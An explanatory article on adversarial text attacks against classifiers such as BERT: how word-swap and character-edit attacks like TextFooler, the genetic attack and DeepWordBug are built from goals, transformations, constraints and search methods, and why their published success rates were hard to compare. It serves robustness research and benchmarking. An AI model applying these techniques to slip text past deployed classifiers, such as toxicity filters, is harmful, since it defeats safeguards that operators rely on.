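# Modular text-attack frameworks and the benchmarking of search methods

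## Word-swap attacks on text classifiers and why their results could not be compared

A text attack automatically changes a few words or characters of an input so that a language model gets it wrong. Researchers use these attacks to measure how robust a model is, and sometimes add the altered texts to the training data to try to make the model more robust. Most early attacks targeted text classifiers, and many replaced words with near-synonyms. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reimplemented 16 published attacks in one software toolkit. Papers introducing several of these attacks had claimed higher success rates than earlier ones, but these claims were very hard to interpret.

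### Classifiers, adversarial examples and access

A text classifier takes a text and returns a score for each label in a fixed set, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The scores usually add up to 100%, and the label with the highest score is the model's prediction. Morris and colleagues give an example with a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018 that researchers adapted to many tasks. The classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative with 100% confidence, though any reader would say the two phrases mean the same thing.

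The "Spotless" version is an adversarial example. In the vocabulary used from here on, the model under attack is the victim model, any changed version of the original input is a perturbation, and an adversarial example is a perturbation that makes the victim model wrong and also passes the attacker's tests for a fair change. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write this as a pair of conditions on an original text x and a perturbation x′:

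F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here F is the classifier's prediction, Sim is a measure of how similar the texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. It is easy to check whether the label has changed, but harder to decide whether two texts are similar enough. A "small change" to an image has a fairly obvious meaning, because an attacker can shift many pixels by amounts that no viewer notices. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) points out that every change to a text is visible, and a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Each group therefore had to pick its own rule for which changes to allow.

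Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a change in each part of the input. An attacker with black-box access can only submit texts and see the outputs. Each submission is called a query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of how much work an attack takes. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, give Google's Perspective API, which scores messages for toxicity, as a typical black box. Outsiders can query it freely but cannot inspect the model. The black box in these papers usually returns confidence scores along with the label, which helps the attacker a good deal because they can see a swap lower the correct label's score well before the label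 flips.

### Closeness between words and between sentences

Most attacks use vectors to find substitutes for a word and to judge whether a swap has kept the meaning. A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector, a list of often 200 or 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie near one another. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, which equals u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

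A word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space can serve as candidate synonyms, but they can also include antonyms, since words like "fast" and "slow" appear in similar contexts. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), describes the standard fix, counter-fitting, which quickly adjusts trained embeddings to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each word still has one vector for all its senses, so a substitute can match the wrong sense. The attack of Jin and colleagues, for example, once replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money.

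A sentence encoder turns a sentence or passage into a single vector, and the cosine similarity between the vectors for the original and perturbed texts roughly measures how much of the meaning has survived. Attackers have mostly used the Universal Sentence Encoder. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that its scores have a correlation of 0.782 with the reference ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity. That correlation is decent, but the score for any one sentence is still far from reliable.

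### The datasets

The same five datasets recur throughout this literature. For MR, Yelp and IMDB, the classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. For SNLI and MNLI, it determines whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Alzantot and colleagues attacked an SNLI pair with the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis that a runner wants to head for the finish line. Their victim model classified the pair as entailment with 86% confidence. When they replaced "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis, the prediction changed to contradiction with 43% confidence.

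The sizes and average lengths below are those that Jin and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Material | Training / test examples | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews | 9,000 / 1,000 | 20 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews | 25,000 / 25,000 | 215 |
| Yelp | Whole customer reviews | 560,000 / 38,000 | 152 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs from image captions | 570,000 / 3,000 | 8 |
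| MNLI | Sentence pairs from many genres of speech and writing | 433,000 / 10,000 | 11 |

Text length matters because an attacker has many words to try in a long review but very few in a hypothesis of eight or nine words, especially if the attacker may change only a quarter of them.

### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is the accuracy that the victim model has left once every successful perturbation has taken the place of its original. If the attacker leaves alone the inputs that the model already got wrong, one converts into the other. With accuracy A₀ before the attack and A₁ after it,

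attack success rate = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

Jin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of classifier, from 89.8% to 0.3% on IMDB. Dividing the 89.5-point drop by the original 89.8% gives the 99.7% success rate they report.

The distinction matters most when the victim model is weak. InferSent, another model they attacked, classified only 70.9% of unmodified MNLI inputs correctly, so its accuracy under attack cannot exceed that figure. The attack did not cause the other 29 points of error. Alzantot and colleagues sampled only correctly classified inputs to keep the victim's own mistakes out of the result.

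Some groups reported other measures. Gao and colleagues gave the relative fall in accuracy, which averaged 68% for their LSTM when the attack could make up to 30 character edits per text. This is calculated in nearly the same way as a success rate. But their algorithm works through its allowance of edits without checking whether the label has flipped, so the figure measures the effect of a fixed amount of editing rather than the success of a search for the smallest change that works.

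### The attacks of 2017 to 2020

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, December 2017) presented a white-box attack that flips single characters. It uses gradients to estimate, from one backward pass through the model, which flip would do the most harm. DeepWordBug, which Gao and colleagues presented a month later, does not need gradients. It uses only the victim model's outputs to estimate how much each word contributes to the prediction. It then misspells the words that contribute most ("Artist" becomes "Artsit"), so that they are no longer in a word-level model's dictionary.

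In April 2018 Alzantot and colleagues introduced an attack that used a genetic algorithm to evolve a population of altered sentences over several generations. It swapped whole words, drawing candidates from counter-fitted embeddings. The paper included a controlled test of the genetic search, which succeeded on 97% of IMDB inputs, compared with 52% for a greedy baseline that used the same routine for choosing replacements.

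*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren et al., 2019) introduced PWWS, which draws synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and uses a new formula to decide the order in which to replace words. The formula weights a word's saliency, roughly how strongly the prediction depends on it, by the change in probability that a swap brings. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, also replaces words in order of importance. It takes neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings, then filters them with a part-of-speech check and a sentence encoder. Jin and colleagues presented it as a simple, strong baseline and tested it on BERT, which hardly anyone had attacked before. BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 86.0% to 11.5%.

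Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, changed both the search method and the source of substitute words at once. They took substitutes from HowNet, a knowledge base that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. Words with matching sememes can replace each other. They searched with particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidate texts moves through the possible perturbations and the candidates influence one another's course. In April 2020, Li, Ma and colleagues published *BERT-ATTACK*, which uses BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, to suggest replacements based on the surrounding words. They claimed a higher success rate than the best earlier attacks, with fewer changed words.

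New word-swap attacks still appear. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) propose another genetic algorithm, which they say differs from earlier ones because it uses GloVe embeddings, a widely used set of word vectors, to suggest replacements. Eight years earlier, Alzantot and colleagues had also taken their candidates from GloVe vectors, in counter-fitted form. The new algorithm may well differ in other ways, but the example suggests how hard it is to tell from a description what a new attack adds.

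### Why nobody could rank them

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler's success rates with those of earlier attacks. On IMDB, their table lists 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for the genetic attack. On SNLI, it lists 95.8% and 70.0%. They describe this as a comparison on the same target model and dataset. However, the genetic attack's figures, including the percentage of changed words, exactly match those in its original paper, which tested the attack under conditions that differed in nearly every respect.

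| Condition | Alzantot and colleagues (genetic attack) | Jin and colleagues (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim model on SNLI | Their own network over summed word embeddings | InferSent |
| Inputs | 1,000 from IMDB and 500 from SNLI, all correctly classified | 1,000 random test inputs per dataset |
| Length of IMDB reviews | Cut to 100 words | 215 words on average |
| Most words the attack may change | 20% on IMDB, 25% on SNLI | No stated limit |
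| What counts as success on SNLI | Entailment turned into contradiction, or the reverse | Any wrong label |
| Candidates per word | 8 nearest neighbours | 50 nearest neighbours |
| Filter on candidates | A language model's judgement of fit | Part of speech and a sentence encoder |

Most of the differences seem to favour TextFooler, though the longer reviews and extra filters make it hard to be sure about all of them. With a nine-word hypothesis, the 25% limit lets the genetic attack change only two words, and the attack must also produce one particular wrong label out of two. These restrictions surely account for some of the 26 points on SNLI, but the table doesn't show how many. In their *Reevaluating* paper, Morris and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether TextFooler also searches better.

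The rules for a valid change can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. When changing characters, Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled their classifier on more than 90% of inputs, even when they counted only wrong predictions made with at least 90% confidence. For word swaps, they required a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they excluded function words such as "the". With one or two swaps per sentence, they found just 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly. The victim model and dataset also differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the strict rules clearly left few adversarial examples to find.

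Even a researcher who tried to rebuild an attack faithfully could get it wrong. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues complained that each attack had its own code repository, if it had any code at all, and that publications left out small details that the results depended on. The TextFooler paper, for example, gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 between a word and its substitute. But according to a comment in TextAttack's source code, the code that Jin and colleagues released, and some test results, point to 0.5. A researcher who followed the paper would have built a stricter attack than the one that produced the published numbers, and would probably have measured a lower success rate.

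Differences between victim models also make results hard to compare. Morris and colleagues reran BAE, another attack that uses BERT to propose words, against an LSTM trained on IMDB. It succeeded on 88.8% of inputs, compared with the published 73.2%. They had expected a rise because their LSTM was trained with ordinary embeddings, while the one in the BAE paper used counter-fitted embeddings. When they reran the genetic attack on 100 reviews under stricter language rules, its success rate fell from the published 97.0% to 73.0%.

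Their table of published results alongside their own covers five attacks on nine combinations of model and dataset. Of its 45 cells for published success rates, 27 are empty because the original papers used other models or data. No combination has a published figure for all five attacks. Even a full table would have compared whole attacks rather than their individual components. Roth and colleagues observe that many of these algorithms differ from each other in only one component, which suggests separating the attacks into components and changing one at a time.

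## The four parts of a text attack

In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues split an attack into a transformation, a set of constraints, a search method and a goal function. The transformation proposes changed texts, and the constraints remove those that the attacker considers unfair. The search method chooses which remaining texts to try on the victim model, and the goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded. For "Perfect performance by the actor", TextFooler's transformation lists words close to "Perfect". Its constraints remove words that are the wrong part of speech or change the meaning too much. The search method tries the rest, and the goal function is met when "Spotless" changes the label to negative.

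### Definitions

Let F be the victim model, x an input that F classifies correctly, y its true class and x′ a perturbation.

The goal function G(F, x′) is true if the attack has succeeded and false otherwise. In untargeted classification any wrong label is a success, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. The goal function also returns a score, which tells the search method how close a failed attempt came. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write the usual score for untargeted classification as

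score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

where F_y(x′) is the probability that the model gives to the true class. The original sentence about the actor scores 0.01, because the model is 99% sure that it is positive, and the "Spotless" version scores about 1. The formula presupposes that y is still the right answer for x′. Nothing in the goal function checks this, so the constraints have to ensure it.

The transformation T takes a text and returns a set of candidates, without regard to the goal or the constraints. It usually changes one word at a time, and the attack applies it again to change more. Most transformations use a word list or an embedding space and don't need access to the victim model. HotFlip's is an exception because it needs the model's gradients.

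Each constraint C_j(x, x′) is a Boolean test of a perturbation against the original, true if the perturbation passes. With m constraints, the search space is

S(x) = { x′ ∈ T(x) : C_j(x, x′) is true for every j from 1 to m }

where T(x) now stands for everything that repeated use of the transformation can produce from x. An adversarial example is a member of S(x) for which G is true, and the search method is the procedure that looks for one. An attack can therefore fail because S(x) contains no adversarial example, or because the search missed those that it contains. The success rate alone does not separate the two.

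### Notions that are easy to confuse

When there are more than two labels, a text that meets the attack's goal can score lower than one that doesn't. Suppose an SNLI pair's true label is entailment, and one perturbation leaves the model at 45% entailment, 50% contradiction and 5% neutral. It succeeds with a score of 0.55. Another perturbation leaves the model at 38% entailment, 31% contradiction and 31% neutral. It scores 0.62 but fails, because entailment is still the most likely label. The pseudocode that Yoo and colleagues give for greedy search tests only the highest-scoring candidate at each step, so it would pass over the successful text and continue from the failed one.

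The same goal can have a different score. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, borrowed one from attacks on image classifiers:

score(x′) = −max( log F_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} log F_k(x′), −κ )

This score compares the true class with its strongest rival and stays below zero as long as the true class leads. The constant κ limits how much the score rises when the rival leads by a wide margin. The score puts the two SNLI perturbations in the right order, but Berger and colleagues ran all their attacks with both scores and found no difference. This is expected on MR, because with two labels both scores rank candidates the same way. The result on SNLI, which has three labels, is more informative.

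Transformations and constraints both affect which texts the search can reach, but a transformation adds candidates while a constraint can only remove them. Either can enforce the same requirement. TextFooler proposes words of any part of speech, then uses a constraint to reject those whose part of speech differs from the original word's. The HowNet transformation in TextAttack, which the particle swarm attack uses, proposes only words with the same part of speech. Someone who read only the swarm attack's list of constraints would therefore miss that it preserves part of speech.

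The search space is the set of changes an attack may make, and the search method is the procedure for choosing among them. Researchers sometimes change both when they mean to change only one. Berger and colleagues tested a baseline that passes over the sentence repeatedly, sampling random substitutes. To run it, they had to lift the rule that an attack may change each word only once. The baseline could then change "good" to "decent", and "decent" to a word that is a neighbour of "decent" but not of "good". They call it a stronger attack because the methods they compared it with could not make such changes.

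### How many perturbations there are

Suppose that a text has W words and, with T now standing for a number, that each word has T possible substitutes. Each position then offers T + 1 choices, the substitutes plus the original word. The choices multiply across positions, and one of the resulting texts is the unchanged original, so the number of perturbations is

(T + 1)^W − 1

A 20-word sentence with 8 substitutes for each word has 9²⁰ − 1 possible altered versions, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. At a thousand queries per second, trying them all would take about 385 million years. This is why Yoo and colleagues rule out exhaustive search and why the field needs search methods that try only some of them.

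The formula gives an upper bound, and constraints can greatly reduce the actual number. If the attack may change at most 20% of the words, which was the genetic attack's limit on IMDB, it can alter up to four of the 20 words. The count is then the sum of C(20, i) × 8^i for i from 1 to 4, where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i words out of 20. The total is about 20 million texts, which would take less than six hours at the same speed.

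Words also differ in how many substitutes they have. If word i has T_i substitutes, the number of perturbations is (T_1 + 1)(T_2 + 1)…(T_W + 1) − 1, where a word the attack isn't allowed to change contributes a factor of 1. Attacks normally leave stop words (very common words such as "by" and "the") unchanged. In "Perfect performance by the actor", that leaves three words to change, and 8 substitutes for each give only 728 perturbations. Long texts under loose rules do have too many perturbations to search completely, as is usually said, but a short text under strict rules may have so few that any search method can try them all.

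### Five attacks taken apart

The table follows the recipes in TextAttack, where Morris and colleagues fix each attack's four parts and their settings. All five recipes also forbid changing stop words or changing the same word twice.

| Attack | Goal function | Transformation | Further constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Any wrong label | 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
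| Genetic attack (Alzantot and colleagues) | Any wrong label | 8 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Share of words changed, word distance, fluency according to a language model | Genetic algorithm |
| PWWS | Any wrong label | WordNet synonyms | None | Greedy, by word importance weighted by the effect of the best swap |
| Particle swarm attack | Any wrong label | HowNet words with matching sememes | None on meaning or fluency | Particle swarm optimization |
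| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing characters | Number of character edits | Greedy, by word importance |

No two rows differ in just one part. PWWS and the swarm attack come fairly close, since neither constrains meaning beyond its choice of word list, but they use different lists and different search methods. Either difference could cause a gap between their success rates.

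A recipe can differ from the published attack of the same name in small ways that change the search space. The recipe for the genetic attack accepts any wrong label on SNLI, which the original did not. The original PWWS also replaced names of people and places. According to Roth and colleagues, it used the most frequent name of the same type from texts of another class. The PWWS recipe lists only the WordNet swap. For the swarm attack, Morris and colleagues merged three sets of HowNet synonyms into one, because a toolkit cannot supply a separate set for every dataset. They note that the larger set makes their version slightly more successful.

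On sentence pairs, the recipes for TextFooler, the genetic attack and the swarm attack alter only the hypothesis. The recipes for PWWS and DeepWordBug have no such rule, so on SNLI they can also alter words in the premise.

### Changing only the goal

Morris and colleagues suggest using TextFooler against a translation model to illustrate what exchangeable parts make possible. A translation model outputs text instead of class probabilities, so the attack needs a goal other than "any wrong label". One alternative in TextAttack is to produce a new translation that shares no words with the old one. Another is to get the lowest possible BLEU score, a standard measure of how many word sequences two texts have in common.

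The transformation and the constraints can stay as they were, so S(x) remains the same set of English sentences, but different members of it now count as adversarial examples. The search also takes a different route through the set, because the order in which it changes words depends on the score, which comes from the goal function.

Constraints that preserve meaning may not guarantee that a changed output is an error. With a sentiment classifier, a perturbation that keeps the meaning should also keep the correct label, so any change of label is an error. A translator that receives a synonym, however, may correctly produce a different word, which is presumably why the goals for translation demand such drastic changes. The guarantee can also fail for classifiers. The *Reevaluating* paper by Morris and colleagues describes a hypothetical classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English.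 Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Some goals require changes to the other parts as well. Input reduction removes as many words as possible while keeping the prediction the same, which researchers use to show that a model relies on words it should not. TextFooler's transformation swaps words one for one, so it cannot shorten a text. The TextAttack recipe for input reduction deletes words instead and has no constraint on meaning.

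Most recipes are still tied to one kind of task. TextAttack's current documentation lists a single exception, an attack that inserts invisible characters, look-alike letters and similar disguises. The user can choose its goal and run it against classifiers, translators or models that pick out names in a text. It probably works across tasks because a human reader barely sees the changes.

### Cases that do not fit neatly

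Some attacks take their substitutes from a masked language model such as BERT. BAE hides a word and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions. BERT ranks words by how well they fit the sentence, so the transformation itself favors words that suit the context, whereas the genetic attack relies on a constraint for this. But a word that fits can still change the meaning. Both "delicious" and "awful" fit in "The food was ___", so BAE still needs a sentence encoder to help preserve the meaning.

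Attacks are harder to compare when they use different kinds of transformation. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) describes two versions of an attack called A2T, one using embedding neighbours and the other BERT's guesses, with nominally the same constraints. But the BERT version also brings in a fluency filter that the embedding version lacks, so a difference in results could come from the filter or from the new source of words.

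BERT's predictions also depend on the rest of the sentence. Changing the third word can therefore change the substitutes for the seventh, which doesn't happen with a synonym list. As a result, the texts an attack can reach depend on the order in which it replaces words. The simple count of perturbations no longer applies either, because T is no longer fixed.

A cap on the number of candidates, such as TextFooler's 50 neighbours per word, causes less trouble. TextAttack stores the cap as a setting of the transformation, although it works as a restriction. It could also be written as a Boolean constraint that the new word must be among the old word's 50 nearest neighbours, and S(x) would be the same. However, the order of the steps matters. If TextFooler takes 50 neighbours and the part-of-speech test rejects 30, it keeps the remaining 20 and does not look for more. An attack that applied the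 test before the cap could end up with 50.

The genetic attack's fluency rule is harder to fit into the definition above. A language model ranks all candidates for a position, and the attack keeps the best four, so whether "spotless" survives depends on which other words the transformation proposed. If it ranked third among 8 candidates but twelfth among 50, raising the cap from 8 to 50 would remove it from the search space, even if it is the only word that would fool the model. Under the definition, proposing more candidates can only enlarge S(x). No test of the form C_j(x, x′) can express this rule, because the rule also depends on the competing candidates. TextAttack can still implement it, since a constraint there receives the whole list of candidates at once. A later, faster version of the genetic attack replaces the ranking with a limit on how much less probable a substitute may be,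 which makes the constraint Boolean again.

Comparing each perturbation with the previous step instead of the original text creates a different problem. The TextFooler recipe does this for sentence similarity, and the recipe for the original genetic attack does it for word distance and fluency. The choice makes no difference for word distance, because an attack that may change each word only once always replaces an original word.

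Small losses in sentence similarity can add up when each step is compared only with the previous text. The TextFooler recipe uses angular similarity, which is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two sentence vectors. A minimum of 0.9 allows an angle of up to 18 degrees per step. By the triangle inequality, five steps can turn the vector by at most 90 degrees, which would reduce its similarity to the original to 0.5. This will rarely happen, since all five swaps would have to turn the vector in the same direction. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original would rule it out.

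The order of the swaps now matters too. One order might reach a given text through two modest changes, while another begins with a large change that the constraint rejects. The original input then no longer determines S(x), so two search methods with identical constraints can face different search spaces.

Even a constraint that always compares candidates with the original text can keep a search from reaching a valid perturbation, because TextAttack filters candidates at every step, before passing them to the search. For example, an attack might be allowed to change word endings but not to introduce new grammatical errors. "The dogs bark" is then a valid perturbation of "The dog barks" and belongs to S(x) as defined. But a search that changes one word at a time would have to pass through "The dogs barks" or "The dog bark", and the grammar checker rejects both, so the search never reaches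 "The dogs bark".

Some search methods have also skipped constraint checks. The genetic and swarm attacks combine two candidate texts into a new one, an operation called crossover. Yoo and colleagues report that the original implementations of both did not check whether the new text satisfied the constraints. Their own version of the genetic attack retries a failed crossover up to 20 times, then uses one of the two parent texts if none of the attempts pass. Part of the genetic attack's published success could therefore have come from texts that its own constraints forbid.

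So a programmer can replace one part without changing the code of the others, but the parts' effects are independent only under further conditions. The substitutes for a word must not depend on earlier swaps, each constraint must check a perturbation by itself and against the original, and every text that the search creates must go through the constraints. Yoo and colleagues largely met these conditions in their comparison of search methods, using substitutes from fixed sources and minimum similarities between x and x′. Swapping the search method in the unmodified TextFooler recipe gives a less clean experiment, because whether the sentence-similarity rule allows a text still depends on the route the search took to reach it.

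### How the survey extends the scheme

Roth and colleagues use the same four parts and sort the literature by part instead of by attack. They divide transformations into replacing, inserting, deleting and reordering tokens (the words or characters an attack works on), and their revised version adds merging. The revised version also includes the unusual goal of making the model take as long as possible to process a text, whatever answer it gives.

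Their most useful addition is to split the search method into the order in which an attack goes through the text and the scoring function, which estimates how much a change will harm the model's prediction. An attack can measure this effect by querying the model for every candidate, or estimate it from gradients. Some attacks use gradients to make a shortlist and then query the model only for the candidates on it. Two attacks can thus follow the same search procedure but use very different amounts of computation. "Score" here includes gradient approximations of the effect of changes the attack has not yet tried, as well as the output of the goal function.

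Roth and colleagues group constraints into readability, meaning, distance and performance, but the performance group includes devices that make an attack more successful. One adds tokens to the list of substitutes. This enlarges the search space, so under the definition used here it is a transformation, not a constraint. Another, from HotFlip, permits a character change only if the result is not in the model's vocabulary. This is a Boolean test, but it helps the attack succeed and does not keep the text understandable to a reader. Counting it among the rules that keep an attack fair would make HotFlip look more constrained than it is.

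The first version also called the scheme broadly applicable to other classes of attack, but the revised one says that applying it to methods that train a model to write adversarial examples is not straightforward. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) likewise distinguishes token-modification attacks, which have the four parts, from generative attacks. A trained generator produces a whole text at once, so there may be no list of candidates to filter and no separate search to replace. A researcher would therefore have to decide what a generator's parts are before comparing two generators part by part.

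## How TextAttack and OpenAttack build attacks from parts

TextAttack represents each of the four parts as a separate Python object. An attack object connects them and runs them on one input at a time. OpenAttack, which a group at Tsinghua University released a few months later, shares components more loosely and so covers kinds of attack that TextAttack left out.

### One attack from start to finish

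TextAttack's *Attack API Reference* gives an example of a small attack on a BERT classifier trained on IMDB, run on the sentence "I really enjoyed the new movie that came out last month." Any wrong label counts as success. The transformation draws up to 50 substitutes for a word from its neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and each substitute must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word. The attack may not change stop words or the same word twice. The search is greedy and takes words in order of importance.

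The attack sends texts to the classifier through a model wrapper, short code that takes a list of texts and returns a list of predictions. At first, Morris and colleagues had TextAttack inspect each model and its tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units a model reads) and convert the data to suit them. This kept failing on unusual models, such as those that took plain text and had no tokenizer, or those that expected a table. Now users who supply an unusual model also write its wrapper, and TextAttack includes wrappers for common software libraries.

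TextAttack then stores the sentence in an object called AttackedText, which keeps the original string and inserts each substitute into it, preserving its punctuation and capitals. Older attack code often split a text into tokens, discarded the original and edited the tokens. Morris and colleagues describe how this caused trouble with capital letters and word boundaries. For example, an attack could turn "aren't" into "aren'too" by replacing part of a word with a whole word.

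For a sentence pair, AttackedText joins the two texts with a space before passing them to the transformation and the constraints, then separates them again for the model. When an attack on SNLI changes only the hypothesis, the constraints therefore compare texts that include the same premise. A sentence encoder will probably find these more similar than the original and changed hypotheses alone, so the same threshold becomes easier to meet.

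TextAttack then makes its first query to the victim model, using the unchanged sentence. If the model already gets it wrong, TextAttack marks the input as skipped. Otherwise, the attack passes the result to the search method, which controls the rest of the run. In TextAttack's source code, the search method receives one function that returns valid candidates for a text and another that scores them on the victim model.

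TextAttack applies constraints that depend only on a word's position or identity before it generates any candidates. These pre-transformation constraints can exclude stop words, words that the attack has already changed, very short words, words beyond a certain point in the text, or one half of a sentence pair. In the example, excluding "I", "the", "that" and "out" leaves seven words, for which the transformation could produce up to 350 candidates, compared with 550 for all eleven. Rejecting the forbidden changes afterwards would usually leave the same candidates but take longer.

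The transformation now generates substitutes. The greedy search in the example requests them for one word at a time, so it receives at most 50 per request. TextAttack removes any candidate identical to the current text, then applies the remaining constraints in sequence, checking only the texts that passed the previous constraint. Running a fast test, such as word similarity, before a slow one, such as a sentence encoder, therefore saves time. Finally, TextAttack sorts the remaining candidates alphabetically so that their order is always the same.

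The search sends some or all of these texts to the goal function, which queries the model in batches of 32 by default. For each text, the goal function returns the model's output, a score and whether the attack has succeeded. If it hasn't, the search picks a text to continue from and requests more candidates. The search stops when it succeeds, has nothing left to try, or has used up its query budget. According to TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*, the budget is unlimited unless the user sets one. Two attacks run with default settings can therefore use very different numbers of queries, which their success rates don't measure.

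### Caching

Searches often return to a text they have already tried, especially genetic and swarm searches, where several candidates can evolve into the same sentence. TextAttack stores the model's output for each text and reuses it when the text comes up again. It also stores the results of constraints and, for deterministic transformations, the lists of candidates. When a cache is full, TextAttack deletes the least recently used entry. The cache for model outputs holds about a million entries, and the other two hold 32,768 each. TextAttack empties all three after each input.

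Morris and colleagues report in the original TextAttack paper that caching alone made the genetic attack five times faster. They later measured how often two attacks on BERT repeated themselves across 100 SST-2 inputs, short extracts from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

| Attack | Average queries per input | Answered from the cache | Left for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 1,029 | 736 (72%) | 293 |
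| Particle swarm attack | 3,745 | 3,080 (82%) | 665 |

On these figures, the cache reduces the genetic attack's calls to the victim model by a factor of 3.5 but speeds up the attack fivefold. The rest of the speedup may come from storing constraint results, since this attack also runs a language model to judge fluency. The two measurements may also have used different settings.

The table affects how to read query counts in general, because Morris and colleagues count a repeated request as a query even when the cache answers it. An attacker paying for each call to a commercial classifier could also cache the answers and pay for only 293 calls, as long as the classifier always gave the same answer to the same text. A count that includes repeats therefore exaggerates the cost of genetic and swarm searches compared with methods that seldom revisit a text.

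Caching doesn't help with texts that are new to an attack, so long runs remain slow. TextAttack can also spread the work over several graphics processors, the chips that run the models. Each processor attacks one input at a time and takes the next from a shared queue.

### The recipes in 2020 and today

A recipe is a short class that takes a model wrapper and returns a finished attack with all its settings. The 16 recipes of 2020 share many parts. Eight use greedy search with word importance ranking, three use a genetic algorithm, three use a simpler greedy search, one uses beam search, and one uses particle swarm optimization. Six take their substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings. Thirteen try to make a classifier give a wrong label, and the other three are input reduction and two attacks on translation models. Morris and colleagues could often add a new attack by writing only one or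 two new components.

TextAttack can also augment training data without a search, by applying a transformation and constraints to training texts and keeping the results as extra examples. Alternatively, it can run a full recipe against the model during training, so that the model learns from the adversarial examples. Morris and colleagues tested this on an LSTM with 3,000 training examples from SST-2. With ordinary training, the LSTM had an accuracy of 77.3%, which TextFooler cut to 2.2%. After 20 rounds of training on TextFooler's examples, accuracy under the same attack was 29.6%, but accuracy on unchanged texts had fallen to about 62%.

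The library is still under development. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, verified the files of version 0.3.11 on August 14, 2026. The package page that Morris and colleagues maintain now lists 21 recipes, though its text still gives the old figure of 16, and it describes the software as being in an "alpha" stage. The five additions are:

- A2T, a fast attack meant for adversarial training
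- CheckList, which swaps names and expands or contracts phrases such as "isn't"
- CLARE, which uses a masked language model to replace, insert and merge words
- LEAP, a variant of particle swarm search with WordNet synonyms
- Bad Characters, the attack with invisible and look-alike characters

CLARE and Bad Characters introduced new kinds of transformation. LEAP mostly changes the search. It also takes its substitute words from WordNet instead of HowNet and limits the share of words it may change, so comparing LEAP with the older swarm recipe would not isolate the effect of the new search.

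According to TextAttack's *Releases*, the previous release introduced prompt augmentation, which rewords a prompt and collects a large language model's answers to each version. Its example swaps "movie" for "film" in a request to classify a review, then checks whether the answer is still "positive". This measures a model's sensitivity to ordinary rewording rather than its resistance to attack, because it doesn't search for the most damaging wording.

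### Do the rebuilt attacks match the originals?

To check the recipes, Morris and colleagues ran five of them and listed the results next to the published ones. They sampled 1,000 inputs from each dataset except IMDB, where they used 100. The genetic and swarm attacks needed more than four days for 1,000 IMDB reviews. Where a published figure exists, the table shows the published success rate followed by TextAttack's, both in percent. AG News contains news texts sorted by topic.

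| Victim model and dataset | TextFooler | BAE | Particle swarm | Genetic | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MR | 96.2 → 97.4 | 70.2 → 74.4 | – | – | – |
| LSTM, SST-2 | – | – | 93.8 → 96.5 | – | – |
| LSTM, IMDB | 99.7 → 100.0 | 73.2 → 88.8 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 97.0 → 73.0 | – |
| LSTM, AG News | 95.8 → 95.3 | – | – | – | 72.5 → 83.4 |
| BERT, MR | 86.7 → 88.7 | 48.3 → 61.5 | – | – | – |
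| BERT, SST-2 | – | – | 91.2 → 91.3 | – | – |
| BERT, IMDB | 85.0 → 100.0 | 45.9 → 55.6 | 98.7 → 100.0 | – | – |
| BERT, SNLI | 95.5 → 96.3 | – | 78.9 → 91.8 | – | – |
| BERT, AG News | 86.7 → 79.5 | – | – | – | – |

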